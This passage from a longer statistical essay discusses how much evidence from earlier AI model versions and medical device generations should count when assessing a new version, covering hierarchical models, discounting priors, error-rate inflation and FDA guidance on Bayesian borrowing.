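
AI evaluators have begun to use hierarchical models, but mostly to organise the results of tests on current AI models, not to carry evidence from one version to the next. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and software package from the UK AI Security Institute. The method groups repeated attempts within a test item, items within a subdomain such as a single benchmark, subdomains within a domain such as coding, and domains within an AI model. Estimates at each level shrink towards the level above.

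Their first example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Counting every question equally gives an overall score of about 78%, because there are many more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, with a much wider range of uncertainty. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the two domain scores would also remove the imbalance, but this would not give a reliable measure of the uncertainty.

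Their second example compares the same model with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Standard significance tests showed GPT-4o ahead on two of them, and the hierarchical model gave similar results. It mainly added estimates of the gaps, about 13 points on a coding benchmark and 5 on a reasoning one, which had looked similar in the significance tests. Each benchmark had hundreds or thousands of questions, so the hierarchical model shrank the estimates only slightly.

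The third example is closer to the problem of scarce evidence. Luettgau and colleagues ran four AI models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. Each model usually passed all its attempts at a task or failed all of them. A beta-binomial model, which lets each task have its own success rate, fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial model. Its estimates also indicated that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level, but o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

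This pattern affects how much evidence a model's test record provides. If ten attempts at a task nearly always end the same way, 1,650 attempts at 165 tasks are closer to 165 independent trials than to 1,650. An assessor who counted every attempt as independent would make sᵢ² too small and trust the record too much. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found similar excess variation on two other benchmarks, AIME 2025 and Toolathlon. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use three levels (scenarios, instances and samples) to separate random variation between runs from real differences between tasks.

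*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies a related model to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two language models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, according to *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards agency that published the work. The second measure usually matters more for safety, since users won't confine themselves to the test prompts. The hierarchical approach gave narrower intervals for that measure than simple averages did, but required more assumptions.

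Hierarchical models may help most when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and finds that those ignoring the nested structure give biased estimates, which can create false differences between models. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results.

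The prior for the spread needs as much care here as with devices. In their first two examples, Luettgau and colleagues use priors that put 95% of the probability on spreads below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale. Claude's coding and reasoning scores are about 1.8 apart on that scale, a difference that is very unlikely under such a prior. Thousands of questions were enough to override it. If a new model had only twenty test results, the same prior could pull its estimate strongly towards the average.

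Luettgau and colleagues also suggest using one model's results to predict those of an untested model from the same developer or family. They propose this as an extension and do not estimate how much models within a family differ.

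## Limiting how much old evidence counts

With only two or three earlier versions, analysts can barely estimate the between-version spread τ, so a hierarchical model may borrow far too much or too little from them. Many analysts therefore limit the influence of old data more directly, which statisticians call *discounting*. The FDA's 2026 draft gives the example of testing a drug in children after it has worked in adults. If the prior included the adult results at full weight, they would already meet the usual criteria for success and would often outweigh the children's results, whatever those were.

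### Counting the borrowed patients

Discounting methods have different settings that are hard to compare, so the draft suggests translating them into a common measure such as the effective sample size (ESS). By the FDA's 2010 formula, ESS = n × V₁/V₂, the invented device trial of 100 patients borrows 84 patients when τ = 0.02, which is just under the number it enrols. The agency treats borrowing more patients than a trial enrols as a warning sign that the prior may be too strong, though it decides this case by case.

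For a yes-or-no outcome, analysts can often read the ESS directly from the prior. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains that the two parameters of a beta distribution act as counts of earlier patients with and without the event. A Beta(5, 79) prior therefore counts as 84 patients, five of whom had an adverse event.

If the amount borrowed depends on the new results, so does the effective sample size (ESS). The 2026 draft calls for reporting the ESS, including its mean and maximum, across the whole plausible range of outcomes, and again once the trial is over.

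### A fixed discount: the power prior

The simplest method raises the likelihood of the old data, L, to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

p(θ | old data) ∝ L(θ | old data)^a₀ × p₀(θ)

The starting prior p₀ is usually vague. Each old patient counts as a fraction a₀ of a new patient, so a₀ = 0 discards the old data and a₀ = 1 pools them fully with the new data.

The two earlier generations of the device had 48 adverse events in 800 patients. With a₀ = 0.105, they count as 84 patients with about five events. Adding the new generation's 4 events in 100 patients gives about 9 in 184, or 4.9%, the same estimate as the hierarchical model with τ = 0.02. If a₀ is at most 0.125, the earlier generations count as no more than the 100 patients in the new trial.

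The same arithmetic applies when no trial has failed. If two predecessors passed 2,000 trials between them and a₀ is 0.5, their results count as 1,000 trials, added to the new version's own 1,000. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate, compared with 0.1% for complete pooling and 0.3% without borrowing.

The FDA draft says the power prior is simple to implement but may perform worse than methods that respond to the new data. The power prior would lower a new rate of 15% to 10.9%, as would the hierarchical model with a fixed τ.

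A fixed a₀ also doesn't limit how much the old data can count in total. If there were ten times as many old patients, they would count as 840 patients with the same a₀, whereas in the hierarchical model with τ = 0.02 and two earlier generations, the old data can never count as more than 94. An AI developer with a billion logged requests would still count a million of them at a₀ = 0.001. It therefore seems safer to decide first how many observations the old data should count as, and then calculate a₀.

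### Discounts that respond to the new data

The draft calls a method *static* if it borrows the same amount regardless of the new trial's results, and *dynamic* if it borrows less when old and new results differ. Dynamic methods give some protection against *prior-data conflict*, meaning new data that would be surprising if the prior were right, but they have more settings to choose and justify.

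The *commensurate prior* is a dynamic method that centres the new version's rate on the old one:

θ_new ~ Normal(θ_old, η²)

A small η (eta) keeps the two rates close together, and a large one lets them differ. The analyst puts a prior on η, and the gap between old and new results updates it. A wide gap makes large values of η more plausible, so the model borrows less. The draft describes commensurate priors as an extension of the power prior and says one of the main challenges is deciding how fast borrowing should decline.

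One old rate and one new rate give only one gap from which to estimate η. Suppose an analyst uses no prior for η and picks the value that makes the observed gap most probable. If 8 of the 100 new patients have an adverse event, sampling error alone can explain the gap from the old 6%. The best-fitting η is then zero, all 800 old patients count in full, and the estimate is 6.2%. With 10 events, the best-fitting η is 3.1 points, the 800 old patients count as only 54 new ones, and the estimate is 8.6%, which is above the illustrative limit of 8%. A full prior for η would smooth out this jump, but it would also determine much of the result.

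Dynamic discounting also applies when the new version looks better than the old ones. With 2 events in the new trial, the gap is again four points, the old patients again count as 54, and the estimate falls to 3.4%. A trial that has few events by chance can therefore reduce the influence of a predecessor's bad record.

*Elastic priors* let the analyst choose the curve that sets how much old evidence to borrow, based on how similar it is to the new evidence. This flexibility may make any particular curve harder to justify.

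### The robust mixture prior

A *robust mixture prior* combines an informative prior, built from the old data, with a vague one:

p(θ) = w × p_informative(θ) + (1 − w) × p_vague(θ)

The draft interprets the weight w as the probability that the old data apply. Once the new results are in, Bayes' theorem updates it:

w′ = w·f₁ / (w·f₁ + (1 − w)·f₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the probability densities of the observed rate under the informative and vague priors. The informative prior's weight rises if it predicted that rate better.

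In the device example, suppose the informative prior has a weight of 0.80, a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The vague prior has a weight of 0.20 and the same mean, but a standard deviation of 20 points. The new trial's standard error is 2.375 points. The table uses a normal approximation and compares the mixture with the informative prior alone, which discounts the old evidence by a fixed amount.

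| Events in 100 new patients | Updated informative weight | Estimate, fixed discount | Estimate, mixture | Patients borrowed by the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 75 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 8.2% | 8.3% | 62 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 10.9% | 12.9% | −32 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 13.6% | 19.7% | −5 |

The mixture works well at the extremes, using most of the old evidence when the new rate is 4% and almost none when it is 20%. At 15%, two and a half times the old rate, the old data still pull the estimate down by about two points. Even a rate of 12%, double the old average, raises the informative weight slightly, to 0.85.

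The negative numbers in the last column mean that the old data made the estimate less certain than it would be without them. This happens at 15% because the analyst can't tell which of the two priors applies. The FDA mentioned in 2010 that very different results can "borrow negatively".

The draft describes the mixture as simple to program and the choice of weights as its main difficulty. Starting the informative prior's weight at 0.50 instead of 0.80 would lower its updated weight at 15% from 0.49 to 0.19. With the starting weight kept at 0.80, widening the vague prior's standard deviation from 20 to 100 points raises the informative prior's updated weight at 15% from 0.49 to 0.81, because a vague prior spread so thinly gives every result a low probability. An analyst who made the vague prior as vague as possible, hoping to be cautious, would therefore borrow more from the old evidence.

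The normal approximation also makes the mixture look more responsive than it is, because it holds the standard error fixed and leaves out the long upper tail of a low rate's distribution. An exact calculation, with a beta prior equivalent to 84 patients as the informative part and a uniform distribution as the vague part, gives the informative part a weight of 0.98 at 4%, 0.75 at 15% and 0.24 at 20%.

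### Conflict that a small trial cannot reveal

Dynamic methods can respond only to differences that the new data can show. If the new device trial had 20 patients and 3 of them had an adverse event, the observed rate would again be 15%, but the standard error would be 5.3 points and the informative weight would rise from 0.80 to 0.83. In a trial of 100, the same rate at least halved the odds that the old data were relevant, whereas here it would raise them slightly.

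Changes in the rate of a rare harm are even harder to detect. Suppose the old version caused harm once in a million requests and the new one does so once in 10,000. The new version would have about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests without an event. An assessor who initially gave the old rate an 80% probability and the higher rate 20% would be 82% sure of the old rate after the clean tests. For harms this rare, a dynamic discount is in practice fixed until far more data arrive. The starting weight therefore needs a justification from outside the trial, such as an account of what the developer changed.

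### Worst-case claims from earlier software

All of these methods need a number or a prior for how similar the versions are. Researchers in safety-critical software have studied what an assessor can claim under much weaker assumptions. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only one or two defensible beliefs, such as 95% confidence that a failure rate is below some value. The assessor then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the least favourable result.

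Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, applied this to the familiar argument that a developer's new system should be trusted because the developer's earlier, similar systems never failed. They were mainly interested in software such as nuclear reactor shutdown systems. They call a system perfect if it will never fail, however long it runs, and they treat earlier systems as evidence about q, the proportion of systems from a development process that are perfect.

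In their simplified example, an imperfect system fails once in 1,000 demands on average, and each earlier system has handled 10,000 demands without failure. The assessor starts out 95% confident that q is at least 90%. If this is the only stated belief, no number of clean records raises that confidence. The least favourable prior puts all its probability at 90% or just below it, and the records can't distinguish between the two.

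A second belief, 90% confidence that q is at least 99%, makes learning possible. A process with q = 90% produces ten perfect systems in a row 35% of the time, while one with q = 99% does so 90% of the time. Ten clean records now reduce the doubt from 5% to 2.1%, and fifty reduce it to 0.05%. As in the hierarchical model, more data on the same few products soon stop helping. Running each of the ten systems for a million demands instead of 10,000 would leave the doubt at 2.1%.

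Clean records can increase the doubt. In a more realistic version of the model, Zhao and colleagues required one belief about q and one about the chance that a system is imperfect but passes its tests, without assuming how often imperfect systems fail. Ten clean records then raised the doubt from 5% to 5.7%, because they also fit a process that makes reliable but imperfect systems. Adding a second belief about q and a firm upper limit on that chance often reversed the result, but only if the limit was low enough.

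The argument also depends on the systems being similar. Zhao and colleagues find it most convincing for a product line built by one team with the same methods and tools, under similar budgets and deadlines. They doubt that a developer would often have as many as fifty such products. Perfection is also most plausible for very simple designs, and large language models are far from simple.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies a case closer to successive AI models, in which one system replaces another and the assessor believes the new one is no worse. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new one is at least as reliable. There is then at least an 89% chance that both beliefs are true. In the remaining 11%, the new system might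 fail on every demand, so its worst-case expected failure rate before testing is about 11%.

Ten clean tests lower that figure to 0.5%, and 1,000 lower it to just over 0.1%. More testing cannot take it below 0.1%, because the stated beliefs allow both systems to fail at that rate. To claim a lower failure rate for the new system, the assessor needs to know more about the old one. For example, if the assessor is 50% confident that the old system is perfect, 10,000 clean tests lower the worst case to about 0.004%.

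Littlewood and colleagues also found that using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one can underestimate the failure rate, even when the assessor is certain the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's failure rate has a beta distribution with a mean of 0.1%. Using that distribution as the prior gives an expected failure rate of about 0.0009% after 100,000 tests without a failure, but the expected rate could be as high as 0.0026%, nearly three times as much. This can happen if the developer removed only the frequent failures that testing would have caught anyway, because passing the tests is then weaker evidence that the remaining failures are rare.

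A repair after a failure also creates a new version, so it raises a similar question. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing than to restart the count of clean tests. But this depends on when the failure happened. Suppose it came on the 100th test and 1,000 clean tests followed the repair. Starting from a uniform prior, the whole record gives an expected failure rate of 0.18%, compared with 0.10% for the restarted count. If 5,000 clean tests had preceded the failure, the whole record would give only 0.03%, and restarting would be more conservative.

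## Checking error rates and fixing the plan in advance

Favourable evidence on an old version lets a new version pass with a weaker result, which makes it easier for both good and bad products to pass. The *type I error rate* is the probability of passing a product that is in fact unsafe or ineffective, and *power* is the probability of passing one that is safe and effective. In conventional drug trials, the FDA usually expects a type I error rate of at most 2.5%, and designers aim for a power of 80% or 90%.

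Suppose a maker wants to show that a new version has some benefit, and measures benefit in standard errors of the new trial's estimate y, so that y varies around the true benefit θ with a standard deviation of 1. An old trial of the same size found a benefit of 2. The new version passes if the posterior probability that θ is above zero exceeds 0.975.

Without borrowing, the version passes if y is above 1.96. A useless version does this 2.5% of the time, and a version with a true benefit of 2 does it 52% of the time. If the old data count with weight a, as in a power prior, the posterior mean is (y + 2a)/(1 + a) and the posterior variance is 1/(1 + a). The mean has to be at least 1.96 standard deviations above zero, so the version passes if

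y > 1.96 × √(1 + a) − 2a

| Weight of old data | Result needed to pass | Type I error rate | Power at a true benefit of 2 | Probability of benefit before the new trial | Threshold that restores 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 2.5% | 52% | – | 0.975 |
| Quarter | 1.69 | 4.5% | 62% | 0.841 | 0.986 |
| Half | 1.40 | 8% | 73% | 0.921 | 0.992 |
| Full | 0.77 | 22% | 89% | 0.977 | 0.997 |

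On its own, a result of 0.77 would make a benefit only 78% probable. With twice as much old data at full weight, the required result would fall to −0.6, so the new version could look slightly harmful and still pass. A useless version would pass 73% of the time. If the old trial had instead found no benefit, full borrowing would raise the required result to 2.77. A useless version would then pass only 0.3% of the time, but a version with a true benefit of 2 would also usually fail.

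The same thing can happen when the maker has to show that a product is safe. In the invented device trial of 100 patients, suppose the device passes if there is at least a 95% probability that its adverse event rate is below 8%. Without borrowing, it can pass with at most four events. With τ = 0.005, the 800 old patients count as about 520 new ones, and it can pass with up to eight. A device with a true rate of 8% then passes 59% of the time instead of 9%, and one with a true rate of 12% passes 14% of the time instead of 0.5%. With τ = 0.02, the maximum stays at four events, so the error rate doesn't change.

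Trials with a control group are more complicated, because makers often borrow data only from old control patients. The error rate then depends on how well today's control patients would do, which nobody knows exactly. Suppose the new trial has two equal arms and the maker adds as many old controls as there are new ones. If old and new controls have the same true average, borrowing lowers the type I error rate from 2.5% to 1.6%. It also raises power from 56% to 70% when the true difference between the arms is three times the standard error of one arm's average.

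But suppose care has improved, so today's patients do better than the old ones with or without the treatment. The old controls then make the comparison group look worse than it is. The type I error rate is 11% if the improvement is two standard errors and 36% if it is four. Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, note that the error rate can approach 100% if the difference is large enough and the prior does not adapt.

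### Why strict control removes the gain

A stricter threshold for success can restore the error rate, but it also removes the power gained by borrowing. In the first example, a maker who borrows the old data in full can restore a 2.5% error rate by requiring a posterior probability of 0.997. This moves the required result back to 1.96 and the power back to 52%, so the maker passes or fails exactly as it would have without the old trial. The same happens at half and quarter weight.

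Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, proved that this holds for any method of borrowing, including dynamic ones. The old results are fixed before the new trial starts, so any borrowing method amounts to a list of new results that count as a pass. For many common trial designs, a *uniformly most powerful* test exists, meaning that no other list with the same error rate gives a good product a better chance of passing. That test uses only the new data, so borrowing can at best match it.

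Kopp-Schneider and colleagues use the example of a trial of a cancer drug in 40 children. The drug is uninteresting if 20% or fewer respond, and in an earlier trial 12 of 40 adults responded. Without borrowing from the adult data, at least 13 children have to respond, which gives a type I error rate of 4.3%. A power prior at half weight, a robust mixture prior and a hierarchical model each lower the requirement to 12 and raise the error rate to 8.8%. A power prior that adapts its weight to the new data lowers the requirement to 11 and raises the error rate to about 16%. When the researchers raised each method's threshold to between 0.97 and 0.99 to bring the error rate back below 5%, every method again required 13 responders.

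They also tried an artificial rule that borrows the adult data only when the children's response rate exactly equals the adults'. For this they used a larger adult trial, in which 30 of 100 responded. With a threshold strict enough to control the error rate, the drug would pass if 12 children responded but fail if 13, 14 or 15 did. The rule had less power than an analysis that ignored the adult data.

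The result depends on the old data being fixed. If a maker planned two trials of the same product in advance and pooled them, both results would be random, and the pooled test would have 81% power at a true benefit of 2 with an error rate of 2.5%. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues note that this rarely happens in practice. Another exception is a basket trial, which tests one drug in several diseases at once. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) explains that no single test is most powerful for every pattern of effects in such a trial, so borrowing between diseases can increase power for the patterns researchers care about.

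A claim that borrowing increases power can therefore mislead if it omits the error rate. Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, recommend comparing the borrowing design with an ordinary test that has the same inflated error rate. In the first example, an ordinary test with a 22% error rate also has 89% power.

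### Whether a higher error rate is acceptable

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues conclude that trials that borrow from old data should give up strict control of error rates rather than stop borrowing. A product has only one true effect, although the trial's designer has to consider many possible values for it. If the old data are a good guide to the true value, using them makes a correct decision more likely. Under a strict limit on error rates, the analyst loses this benefit because they have to ignore relevant knowledge.

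The disagreement is easier to see in the share of passing versions that have no benefit. In the first example, full borrowing is equivalent to a prior for θ with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. If that prior accurately describes new versions, only 2.3% of them have no benefit, so the 22% error rate applies to a small group, and about 0.4% of the versions that pass have no benefit. If instead half of new versions have no benefit and the other half have a benefit of 2, about 20% of the versions that pass have no benefit, compared with 5% without borrowing.

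*Bayesian methods* describes a planned analysis of TIGRIS, a trial of a blood-filtering treatment for sepsis. The analysis borrows data from an earlier trial, EUPHRATES. The trial team accepts that the type I error rate will be above 5%, because a stricter threshold would cancel the power gained by borrowing. The team writes that a favourable prior has no advantage if controlling that error rate matters most.

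Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, go further and call the classical error rate "a distraction" in many analyses with informative priors. They object that the 22% figure assumes both that the old trial found a benefit of 2 and that the true benefit is zero. Since the model treats both trials as measuring the same benefit, the old result would have to be a chance result that occurs about 2% of the time. If analysts worry that the benefit differs between the trials, Friede and Röver think they should build the difference into the model, for example with a parameter for the spread between studies, instead of adjusting the threshold for success.

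The main worry with successive versions is a real difference between them, since the old version may have worked and the new one may not. If the old version's true benefit was 2 and the new version has none, full borrowing passes the new version 29% of the time, averaged over the results the old trial could have produced. Modelling the difference is good advice, but two or three versions provide little information about the spread τ, so this approach relies on another prior that could be wrong.

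Calderazzo and colleagues raise a similar problem. A prior's protection against conflict depends on the small probabilities it assigns to extreme values, which experts find hard to judge. Keeping error rates reasonable across the plausible range of true values limits the damage if the prior is wrong. The type I error rate therefore seems worth calculating even when nobody insists on 2.5%.

One proposal is to agree on a maximum error rate in advance. The analyst borrows in full if the resulting decision is no more lenient than an ordinary test at that rate, and otherwise uses the ordinary test. A lower limit on the rate similarly restricts how much power an unfavourable prior can remove. In a second version of the method, borrowing falls to zero as the old and new controls diverge. For a trial without a control group, the method amounts to choosing an error rate. In the first example, allowing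 an error rate of 10% would give a power of 76%.

### The FDA's two positions

In its 2010 guidance on devices, the FDA asks makers to report type I error rates but says it may relax the limit on them. If the earlier evidence is favourable, the new trial may need to provide less information. The agency decides how far to relax the limit case by case, depending mainly on its confidence in the earlier evidence. It is more willing to accept a high error rate that results from a large amount of valid prior data than one that results from a poor choice of studies, and it also considers how serious a wrong approval would be. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022), a report from a forum on disrupted trials, takes this to mean that trust in the old data can justify a "reasonable" increase in the error rate, as long as analysts quantify it.

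If the error rate is too high, the FDA suggests a stricter threshold, a larger trial or a heavier discount. It also lists changes to how the error rate is calculated, such as averaging it over the prior, counting only values at which the product should fail. In the first example, this reduces the figure for full borrowing from 22% to about 14%, because the average includes harmful versions, which pass less often than merely useless ones. Averaging doesn't change the chance that any particular version passes, so a reviewer should know which calculation the maker used.

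The FDA's 2026 draft for drugs and biological products describes two ways to set the threshold. A maker can choose a threshold that keeps the type I error rate at a fixed level, typically 2.5%. The FDA considers this suitable for trials that use Bayesian methods for purposes such as adapting the design midway, and for priors that contain little information. If the prior accurately summarises the existing evidence, the maker and the agency can instead interpret the posterior directly. A posterior probability of 0.98 that the drug works then means a 2% chance that it doesn't, and they decide whether that is low enough. The draft also allows criteria that weigh a drug's benefits against its risks, or the consequences of a wrong approval against those of a wrong rejection.

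Under the draft's second approach, a maker has to report different error rates, including *Bayesian power* and the probability that a positive conclusion is correct. Bayesian power is the probability of success averaged over a prior, and it is 81% for full borrowing in the first example. The FDA wants both calculated under several *design priors*, some of which should be pessimistic. A design prior describes how the true effect might be distributed and can differ from the prior used in the analysis. The earlier assumption that half of new versions are useless is a pessimistic design prior, and it raises the share of passing versions that are useless from 0.4% to 20%.

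The FDA also advises against using the increase in type I error to measure how much a trial borrows. The agency says it is inconsistent to judge a prior that assumes an effect by what would happen if there were no effect. Dynamic methods also borrow less when the new results are close to zero, so the error rate doesn't fully measure their influence.

Comments on the draft were due by 13 March 2026, and many were supportive. The American cancer research association, AACR (2026), called it an important step towards clarity and consistency. According to the regulatory news service RAPS, the drug industry association PhRMA also praised it, and commenters asked for clarifications and new examples. Duke-Margolis' *RWE Collaborative Comment Letter on Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials* (2026) asks the FDA to give examples of future uses, and notes that China's drug regulator released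 its own guidance on Bayesian methods soon after the FDA's draft. Berry Consultants wanted a stronger statement that Bayesian methods also suit simple trials, because it had often encountered the view that only trials with informative priors should use them.

Some statisticians thought the FDA had kept too much of the old approach. Ji reports that the statistician Frank Harrell objects to tying Bayesian decisions to type I error limits, arguing that it creates confusion because decision-makers need the probability that the drug works. Witold, a contributor to Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, was disappointed that the draft puts calibration first, and found the passage on weighing costs too general to design a trial from. One commenter on the blog pointed out that trials without type I error control are largely new, and that the FDA will have to treat companies consistently in them even though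 its reviewers bring different priors. Another commenter thought that European regulators still treat Bayesian methods as needing special justification. The regulators' paper on the subject is not due until June 2028.

The FDA does not appear to have issued a final version. Friede and Röver still cited the guidance as a draft in October 2026.

### The probability of success before the trial

Full borrowing in the first example could also let the maker pass without running a trial. Before the new trial enrols anyone, the prior gives a probability of 0.977 that the new version has a benefit, which is already above the 0.975 required for success. In 2010 the FDA recommended that this probability stay below the success threshold, which rules out such a prior. The agency was concerned that a favourable prior could mask poor results from the new trial.

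The problem would have been less clear from the number of borrowed patients. The FDA's warning sign is borrowing more patients than the new trial enrols, and the old trial is the same size as the new one, so even at full weight it only equals that number. The number of borrowed patients, or effective sample size, measures only how precise the old evidence is, while the prior probability also depends on how favourable that evidence is. If the old trial had found a benefit of 1 instead of 2, the same number of borrowed patients would give a prior probability of 0.84.

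However, a prior can satisfy this check and still allow many errors. If the maker reduced the weight of the old data to 0.96, the prior probability would fall to 0.975, right at the limit, but a useless version would still pass about 20% of the time. At half weight, the prior probability is well below the limit and the error rate is 8%. The FDA says more generally that the prior probability should not be "too high", and decides case by case what that means. The check is best used to catch extreme priors, and a maker who satisfies it still has to calculate the error rate.

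### What the maker has to fix beforehand

These calculations apply to a trial only if the maker follows the plan they are based on. The FDA therefore wants the maker to agree with the agency on the prior evidence and the model before the trial begins, at a formal meeting if necessary. It warns that changing either later may undermine the trial's scientific validity.

The plan must first cover the choice of old studies, unfavourable as well as favourable, with reasons for including or excluding each. In the 2026 draft, the FDA asks makers to set the criteria before they search for studies and to describe the sources they left out. Selective borrowing raises the error rate even when there is only one old study. If neither the old version nor the new one has any benefit, a maker who always pools the two trials passes the new version 2.5% of the time, averaged over the possible results of both.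 Pooling them only if the old result was positive, and otherwise testing the new version alone, raises this to 3.7%.

The FDA notes that it can help to choose the borrowing method before anyone sees the results of the old trials. But a company that makes successive versions will usually know those results already. A simple rule, such as including every version released in the past five years, would at least make it harder to leave out a bad one.

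The maker also has to fix the model and the discount in advance. In the first example, a new result of 1.5 would pass at half weight but fail at quarter weight, so anyone who chose the weight after seeing the result could decide whether it passed. For a dynamic method, the plan has to specify how quickly borrowing declines as old and new results diverge. The FDA also asks makers to explain how the analysis will handle conflict between the prior and the new data, and to plan sensitivity analyses with other reasonable priors.

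Reanalysing old trials to match the new one can also introduce bias. It may be necessary if the old investigators measured the outcome or handled missing data differently. But the FDA warns that a new analysis of finished trials can fit results that were high by chance. Fixing the method in advance gives analysts less opportunity to search for the most favourable analysis.

A minimum size for the new trial keeps strong old evidence from replacing it. The FDA recommends setting the minimum separately for safety and effectiveness, because safety may require more patients. There must be enough new data to check the model's assumptions and the relevance of the old evidence. The new trial also gives doctors experience with the device, which borrowing from old evidence cannot provide.

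The maker then has to show how the design would perform. For a simple trial with one group and a yes-or-no outcome, a statistician can calculate the error rates directly. More complicated designs require simulation. To estimate the type I error rate, the maker sets the true effect at the value where the product should just fail, simulates many trials with the planned prior, sample size and interim analyses, and calculates the fraction that pass. Repeating this with effects at which the product should pass gives the power. If the maker changes the design, it has to rerun the simulations.

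In the draft, the FDA wants the simulations to cover every plausible degree of conflict between old and new data, including no effect in the new population. It also wants complex designs compared with simpler ones to show whether borrowing improves on an ordinary trial enough to justify the extra assumptions. The maker submits the simulation code so that reviewers can check the results. After the trial, it also submits the analysis code, the software versions and, for methods that use random sampling, the random seeds needed to reproduce the calculation.

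### Switching methods and rejected priors

A Bayesian analysis and a conventional one can reach different conclusions from the same data, and the FDA accepts that both may be scientifically valid if the investigators planned them in advance. It advises against switching from one to the other after a trial has begun. Suppose a maker plans to analyse the new trial alone and gets a result of 1.2, short of the required 1.96. Full borrowing requires only 0.77, so switching would turn the failure into a success.

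A maker who is free to switch analyses has two chances to pass, even if the second analysis would have been acceptable had it been planned. If neither version has any benefit, each analysis passes the new version 2.5% of the time, averaged over both trials, but using whichever comes out better passes it 4.2% of the time. Reporting only the chosen analysis's error rate would therefore understate the risk. The FDA sees building a prior for a new trial as a legitimate use of old results that don't fit their original plan.

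Others may reject the prior even when everything was agreed in advance. The FDA often consults advisory panels of outside experts, and it warns manufacturers that a panel may question prior evidence the agency has already accepted. Priors based on expert opinion are especially vulnerable. If panel members disagree with those opinions, approval could be delayed or put at risk. The agency has found priors based on clinical trial data less controversial.

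A sensitivity analysis can make such a disagreement easier to resolve. In the first example, a new result of 1.2 passes only if the old data get about two-thirds weight or more. At half weight, the posterior probability of a benefit is 0.964, just short of the required 0.975. A panel member who rejects full borrowing then has to judge only whether the old trial deserves about two-thirds weight. With a new result of 2.5, the version would pass without any borrowing, so the panel would not need to agree on a weight.

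Regulators' doubts often concern the borrowed data more than Bayesian statistics. A commenter on Witold's post wrote that in many cases where people say the FDA rejected a Bayesian analysis, the agency rejected borrowing because it was not comfortable with the old data. The tutorial review *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* similarly describes the main practical difficulty as understanding how similar the earlier studies are and establishing exchangeability in discussions with regulators.

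### Testing exchangeability with the gap statistic

Experts judge whether versions are exchangeable before the trial, but the new data can sometimes show that they were wrong. The FDA's check on the gap between the new rate and the nearest old one uses a *gap statistic*:

G = min |y_new − yⱼ|, taken over the old versions j

The *Bayesian p-value* is the probability, under the exchangeable model, of a gap at least as large as the one observed. If it is very small, the versions may not be exchangeable. The check is meant for cases where everyone agreed that the versions were similar, but the new one then had far more adverse events and no difference between the patients explains the increase.

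With only a few old versions, the check misses many real differences. In the device example, a simplified form of the check predicts the new rate from the two old rates alone, 5% and 7%, with τ fixed at 0.02. The p-value falls below 5% only if at least 13 of the 100 new patients have an adverse event. This happens 42% of the time if the new device's true rate is 12%, twice the old average, and 20% of the time if it is 10%.

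Assuming a larger spread between versions makes the check weaker, because a wider range of results is then consistent with the model. With τ = 0.05, the p-value doesn't fall below 5% until there are 17 events, and the chance of detecting a true rate of 12% drops to 9%. The FDA's full method is probably even less sensitive, because it also lets the new result influence the model's predictions.

With a single predecessor, the check can miss the errors that matter, which are useless versions that pass. In the first example, the old result is 2, and under the model the difference between the two results has a standard deviation of 1.41. The check therefore flags a low new result at the 5% level only if it is below −0.77. But with full borrowing, the new version passes only if its result is above 0.77. The check would flag 22% of useless versions, all of which would fail anyway, and practically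 none of the 22% that pass.

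## What happened with successive medical devices

Medical device makers have rarely calculated how much an older version's record should count. Between 1998 and 2022, the FDA approved 47 devices on evidence that involved Bayesian statistics, but most makers used these methods for other purposes, such as adjusting a trial's size while it ran. Only three devices, all for the heart, borrowed historical data under a strict count, which is slightly too low because it leaves out the Orsiro stent discussed below. By contrast, the FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year because they resemble devices already on the market, usually without a new clinical trial.

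### A heart failure implant that needed the old data

The Optimizer Smart is an implant that sends electrical signals to the heart muscle to strengthen its contractions. An earlier generation, the Optimizer III, failed on the main outcome of a trial with 428 patients. According to the FDA review in Innolitics' *OPTIMIZER Smart System*, a subgroup analysis then found a benefit in less severely ill patients. The maker, Impulse Dynamics, ran a new trial of 160 such patients with the next generation, the Optimizer IV, and borrowed data on 229 patients from the earlier trial.

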